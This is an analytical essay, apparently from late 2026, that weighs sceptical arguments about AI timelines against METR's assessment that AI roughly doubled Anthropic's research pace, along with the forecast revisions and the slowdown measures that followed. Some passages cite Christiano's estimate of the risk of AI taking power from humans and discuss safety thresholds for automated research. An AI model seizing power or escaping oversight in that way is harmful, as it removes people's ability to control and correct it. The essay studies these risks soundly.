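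The results of 2026 count against step 3, at least for projects that take hours or days. In May, Google claimed that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the claim in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* and found several problems. The prompt was thousands of lines long, Google hadn't said how many attempts it took, and the agents could have copied one of the many student operating systems online. But they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. In ARC-AGI-3, better management of what GPT-6 Astra keeps from earlier in a game raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

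These agents worked around the lack of continual learning within one project. A direct test of Patel's argument would compare an agent's first week in a job with its tenth, and neither the operating system project nor ARC-AGI-3 makes that comparison. In November 2026, Patel (2026) still said, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that current AI was worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but couldn't edit his videos.

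### Does scaling need new ideas?

Sutskever made a broader argument in November 2025 in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel. Since about 2020, companies had reliably improved their models by training larger networks on more data. He thought this approach was reaching its limits. Text is limited, and models still generalize far worse than people, who need much less practice to learn a skill and can apply it more widely. A model with a hundred times the computation would be better, but he didn't think it would transform everything. Progress would again depend on new ideas, which nobody can schedule. Like LeCun, Sutskever thinks today's methods are missing something, but he doesn't tie his argument to one architecture. He expected AI that can learn as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years.

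Progress did not stall in 2026. Sutskever's supporters could reply that the faster trend Epoch found came with reasoning models, which were a new idea. But that idea spread through the industry within months, so needing new ideas doesn't necessarily mean a long wait.

Many useful ideas may also be ordinary. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which had improved models more. They found that data had contributed more, and that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better methods of generating synthetic text. Their comparison covers only public datasets and the first stage of training, so it can't show how much the leading companies owe to ideas they keep secret.

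Sutskever's central claim, that models generalize much worse than people, is harder to check. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence against it for small games with exact rules, because the scoring rewards learning as quickly as a person does. Most other skills have no comparable measure of how much practice a model needs.

### Uneven ability and poor reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data and fail unpredictably on others. A system with a high average score can still make errors that no competent person would make, and an employer can't hand over a job to it without knowing where those errors will occur. Karpathy described a related problem from his work on self-driving cars at Tesla. Getting from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and so does each further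 nine. A dependable product may therefore come years after an impressive demonstration.

This argument has fared worst in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of original problems, and its hardest group, Tier 4, is at research level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems.

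The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch revised it in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The revision explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

AI has also gone beyond benchmark problems. In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had put a 60% chance on such a result by 2040. On 26 November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved a second Millennium Prize Problem, the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.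 In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz writes that AI remains remarkably bad at writing.

That contrast fits Marcus's other point, that ability is uneven. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents on tasks in ordinary computer programs, the best model at launch fully completed 20.6% of tasks. The score may not stay low for long, since FrontierMath Tier 4 scores started even lower and rose quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave another example of fast improvement, CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

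Evidence from real work is less encouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released about how their staff use AI. The tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate were much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, and their length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. Naam thinks benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks because a program has to grade the answers.

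Four months is a short period, and staff may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures. Still, his evidence is a reason to think that dates based on time horizons are too early for ordinary research work.

### The cost of reinforcement learning and of long answers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that the methods behind reasoning models would quickly become expensive. A network that learns to predict text gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 30,000 tokens before a program marks its answer right or wrong, so it learns much less from the same amount of computation.

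Companies could still improve their models quickly at first because they had used so little computation for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of training computation, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects METR's trend to slow for this reason but still gives a median of three years to AGI, so someone can accept Ord's point and expect AGI soon.

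Ord's other concern was the cost of *inference*, the computation a model does each time it answers. A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference on every answer. If a model needs ten times as much inference to solve harder problems, each answer costs about ten times as much. An AI could then match an expert and still be too expensive to use widely.

The prices of 2026 support this only for the most demanding work. Todd estimated that some coding tasks that would take a person an hour and cost $30 could be done by Claude for about $0.30. But the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers each went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August, a rate of about $1.5 million per researcher over 220 working days. Todd also noted that the price of renting AI chips had risen by 30% in four months,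 after falling by about 30% a year.

By November, the cost of reinforcement learning had not visibly caused a general slowdown, but the argument that it would hasn't been fully tested. Companies could still increase their total spending quickly in 2026, which made up for the low efficiency. That will become harder when growth in computing power slows, probably around 2030.

### A capability and its effects

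Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their case on the difference between AI's capabilities and their effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A capability exists once some AI system can do a task, but its effects spread only after companies have built products around it and other organizations have changed how they work. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades.

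Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, list the stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users try it, and eventually people and institutions adapt to it. Tests of models measure only the first stage, so even a perfect score can't show that a product is useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore didn't depend on GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had adopted their view because of GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, results on FrontierMath don't refute that view.

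Evidence on adoption mostly supports their view. In McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, only 37% reported that AI had contributed to operating profit, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. That share had not changed from the year before, although more large companies were expanding their use of AI agents. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

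Spending on AI has grown much faster. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if a minority of heavy users, many of them programmers, account for much of the spending, or if companies buy AI well before they learn to profit from it.

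Slow adoption doesn't delay every effect of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone who wants to use AI for an attack doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt it. Slow adoption also doesn't directly delay superintelligence. Scott Alexander's median estimate is that AGI will take ten years to come into wide use in offices, but in Astral Codex Ten he gives a median of only four years for AI to go from AGI to surpassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. On those numbers, AI would probably become superhuman while most offices were still adjusting to the earlier systems.

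Slow adoption could delay superintelligence if it also affected the AI companies, as Narayanan argued in September 2026 that it would. Anthropic had just published a chart of how much of its research Claude was leading. He replied that delegating tasks is several steps away from speeding up progress, and even further from an intelligence explosion. Some software teams already had AI write nearly all their code, yet they still needed engineers and delivered new features only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify, but people would remain the bottleneck because they would still do the essential work in between, which is hard to define.

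This argument is weaker for AI companies than for the rest of the economy, because AI companies adopt their own products quickly, as OpenAI's spending shows, and don't need a regulator's permission to reorganize a research team.

The table below gives the standing of each argument in November 2026.

| Argument | Concerns | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't learn on the job (Patel, Karpathy) | Capability | Weakened for long projects with checkable results; stands for ordinary jobs |
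| Scaling needs new ideas (Sutskever) | Capability | No stall so far; the claim about generalization is largely untested |
| Ability is uneven and unreliable (Marcus) | Capability | Badly weakened in mathematics; stands for messy work |
| Reinforcement learning gets too expensive (Ord) | Pace of capability | Not yet tested, because total spending kept rising |
| Long answers cost too much (Ord) | Mainly effects | Weak for routine coding; stronger for frontier research |
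| Adoption takes decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Effects | Stands, but gives no date for superintelligence |

### Patel's change of mind

In July 2025 Patel gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the notes of the Limitless Podcast. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, and thought it could plausibly come in 2027. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, explains why:

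1. AI has become extremely good at mathematical problems with checkable answers.
2. AI research is similar, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better, and they can measure both.
3. AI will therefore match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years.
4. Automated research will then compress many years of progress into one, and produce AI that can learn in the way people do.

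He hasn't withdrawn his claim that today's models lack continual learning, but he now thinks automated researchers will develop it. The same reply applies to Sutskever's argument, because a need for new ideas implies a long wait only if people have to find them. A report by METR on 5 November also influenced Patel. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by well-specified tests.

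Patel's argument depends heavily on step 2. Ord has pointed out that AI is starting to automate proof, but there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't need a theory of them. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most of its components were already known, and a friend of his at an AI company believes researchers could have combined them two years earlier.

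A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel suggested several reasonable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. But using them takes far more computing power than checking a finished proof, because testing a new training method means training a model. AI researchers would therefore have to wait for experiments in a way that AI mathematicians don't.

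Step 4 has a separate weakness. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) notes that people who forecast late dates often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that the resulting systems would quickly become expert in every other field, because those fields need data that AI companies don't have. METR's report provides no evidence on that question.

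In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding large improvements with a fixed stock of chips and data. His median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

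## 2026: measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what will happen once AI does most AI research. People can try to measure how much AI speeds up that research today, which is a narrower question. During 2026, AI companies published figures about their staff, and in November METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic.

The figures are easy to confuse because they measure different things. AI may let people write code much faster, but their overall uplift will usually be smaller because coding is only part of research. The speed-up of progress, meaning how much faster the models themselves improve, will usually be smaller still because progress also depends on computing power. For example, an engineer who writes eight times as much code might get twice as much research done, and a company full of such engineers might improve its models only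 1.2 times as fast.

### Trials with programmers

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up work is a randomized trial. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

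The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The developers' mistake may matter more today, because most of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR then started a larger trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. But some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI presumably helps most with those tasks, so the trial probably understates the benefit by an unknown amount.

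Neither trial included researchers at a leading AI company. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a controlled experiment on the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise. Companies that believe most in their tools would expect to lose the most by taking them away from half their researchers.

### What the companies count

Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

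METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, he found that researchers got more than a twofold uplift in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree.

Kwa's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about quality, which is also the one Anthropic warns about. Suppose coding accounts for half the value of research, and the only change is that the amount of code rises eightfold. Research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. If coding accounts for a third, the factor is 8^(1/3), or 2. If AI also needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful code has only quadrupled and the factor falls to 1.6.

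Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

In September Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its research. The share of work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. This share is hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people have to spend time checking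 what it did.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the direction. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Naam's data also suggested that the real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI were getting longer only slowly. A system that needs that much help can still save time, but these figures don't show that it is making OpenAI's models improve faster.

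### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, reports a small test of whether agents could manage without people choosing the direction. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

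Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly. Still, the finding is consistent with the poor results METR got when it asked models to design new evaluations. It is also compatible with a large uplift. If people choose the questions and throw out the bad answers, a lab can benefit a great deal from agents that couldn't write an acceptable paper alone.

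### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

All of this evidence concerns the work that goes into a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, instead looked first at how fast the models were improving and then at how much of the change was due to AI.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, figures for training computation, headcounts, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR then wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

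The main remaining measurement is how fast scores rise on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 they have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The result depends a good deal on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that, with these models included, one can no longer argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, as one could from the public models alone.

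| Estimate | Speed-up of Anthropic's progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from the AECI | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

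Anthropic's two estimates come from its *system cards*, the technical documents it publishes with each model, and aren't independent of METR's figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got 1.9 instead of 1.7 because it added newer, unreleased models. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 is therefore mostly one estimate changing as data arrived, so it doesn't show three groups agreeing.

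In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights the range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the lower figure of 1.4. The 1.4 deserves more attention than it got. A ratio can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow, and METR lists unusually slow growth from 2023 to 2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If a more typical company had been gaining 13.5 points a year, Anthropic's new pace would be only 1.4 times that.

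The faster trend that Epoch found in reasoning models may explain some of the slow start. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025. Some of the apparent acceleration could come from Anthropic adopting a method that OpenAI had introduced months earlier.

The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, so METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is less sure about anything broader. METR might equally be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further just before it finished. The AECI has also sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice.

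### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that training computation did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it was growing no faster than before. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks other causes played a larger part when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

This is the most important number in the report and the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Rodriguez outlines that reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. The argument is that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them would explain why it lasted. That is a persuasive case against any single event as the explanation, but several ordinary improvements in a row could keep the pace up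 for a year. METR also lists causes other than AI among the factors it may have underweighted.

The interviews and surveys fit METR's estimate only loosely. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Staff also said that AI was mainly helping researchers rather than doing research by itself, though METR saw some signs that this would change soon.

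METR found no good evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments could stop the acceleration within the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is relevant to the dispute over whether extra research labour helps without extra experiments. If a shortage of experiments already made further labour useless, AI assistance could not have produced most of a doubling, though such a shortage could still develop later.

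The best evidence is missing from METR's report, and METR says the public has to trust its judgement far more than would be ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to models, and that METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and faster progress is attractive to investors. But Anthropic had no control over METR's conclusions, and a finding that AI research may be getting harder to control could put investors off.

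Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what drives the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster too. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

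### Why a doubling needs so much extra labour

A twofold speed-up may sound modest beside the staff's claims of twelvefold productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures are closer than they look. She works at METR but had no part in the report and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Models improve through more training computation and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to more than double their pace to double the total. She estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
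2. Better algorithms come from research labour and from computation for experiments. If both matter equally and the computation is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months the necessary uplift may be about ten.

The table works through the first two steps, assuming computation and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. For a doubling, the total rises from 2 (1 + 1) to 4. Computation still contributes 1, so algorithms have to contribute 3, and the square of 3 is 9.

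| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 3.0 | 5.0 | 25 |

We can also read the same table backwards to check METR. Even if the staff's twelvefold figure is right, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 2.2. If that figure is three times too high, the factor is 1.5. So a threefold speed-up from AI seems unlikely on these assumptions, while a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 needs a large labour uplift, but no larger than the staff report. The assumptions are rough, and the third step would lower all of these speed-ups somewhat.

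Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift is much more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done. It is closer to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the feedback keeps strengthening, which the past year's doubling doesn't establish.

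### The AI Futures revision of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues replaced forecasts less than three months old. They estimated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Two calculations from METR's figures give about the same factor. If AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, the factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. If the effects of the causes multiply and the total factor is 2, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

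A speed-up factor of 1.7 put this measure five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the group had judged that events as a whole were running behind the scenario. The group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive:

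| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in *research taste*, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
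| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The fourth gives December if the staff's estimates of their own uplift are accurate, and July if AI contributed nothing until a year ago. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can drive an explosion, which Erdil disputes.

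The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up later progress. The runs that pass the filter also tend to start with better research taste. In the typical run, AI already matched the median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because growth was slower in the remaining runs.

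The agreement among these methods is weaker than it appears because nearly all of them start from METR's estimate or from data Anthropic produced about itself, so an error there would move most of the dates together. The filter also treats 1.7 as if it were known exactly. Suppose a forecaster gives a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, then sees a report that is ten times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The chance should rise to 29%. It could reasonably go higher if the model behind the 4% was wrong in some basic way. Lifland and colleagues suspect it was, but reached no firm conclusion about where.

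The post's forecasters all now expect an SAR in 2027, if no one deliberately slows development by much. Kokotajlo had given even odds in August of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Their individual estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

### Christiano's forecast and the more cautious readings

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, reached a similar view. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He also put the risk of AI taking power from humans in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if companies proceeded at full speed.

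A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year still makes it less likely than not. If the chance stayed at one in three in each following year, the median arrival date would be in the summer of 2028.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes a lecture in Toronto in which Christiano gave his reasons. He judged that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more investment. He said the pace can't last indefinitely, but he saw no evidence that it would slow within four years. Largely the same argument had persuaded Patel, and the cost of testing new training methods is a problem for it too.

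Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions go in the right direction but some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, so forecasters who changed their minds because of METR should ask why they hadn't done so earlier.

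Many informed people had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. In the spring, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. A result that surprises so many people is a reason both to change one's mind and to look for a mistake, though outsiders are less able than usual to look for one here.

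The measurements address some existing sceptical arguments better than others. Arvind Narayanan had objected that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress. METR's index partly addresses this objection because it measures the models that came out of the research, not how much work people delegated. It doesn't address Karthik Tadepalli's doubt that automated AI research would quickly produce expertise in fields where AI companies lack data. Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Part of the explanation could be that customers can't buy the unreleased models that the estimate depends on, but then revenue should pick up when those models come out.

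### What followed by early December

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more careful. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Doubling the fastest sustained rate is also harder than doubling METR's baseline if that baseline was unusually slow.

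In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the company's next two statements. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed this model had not met the threshold, but warned that the assessment was uncertain. A day later it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. But the second is a forecast by the company and adds no new measurement to METR's.

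McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced several ways of slowing down. Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. He wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon.

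Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will be able to see when training begins. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October filing. It also decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

The effect of these measures on the forecasts depends on how much they would slow research if Anthropic kept to them. Its three unreleased models finished training roughly six weeks apart. A 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for about a third of the time until its successor arrived, but researchers could keep using the previous one. That would slow research only a little, and would hardly count as the "substantial deliberate slowdown" that the AI Futures forecasts exclude. A legally required wait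 of 60 to 90 days might count, because it would leave researchers about two generations behind.

There is less evidence about other companies, and none of it comes from an investigation like METR's. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Anthropic really has doubled its pace, OpenAI has either sped up as well or was previously ahead.

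Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since published a record of how the *perplexity* of its models has improved over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other companies to publish theirs and proposed using the measure to monitor the pace of the whole industry. It would avoid some of the problems with benchmarks, since a company can calculate it for any model on the same text. But it covers only the first stage of training, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from the reinforcement learning that follows.
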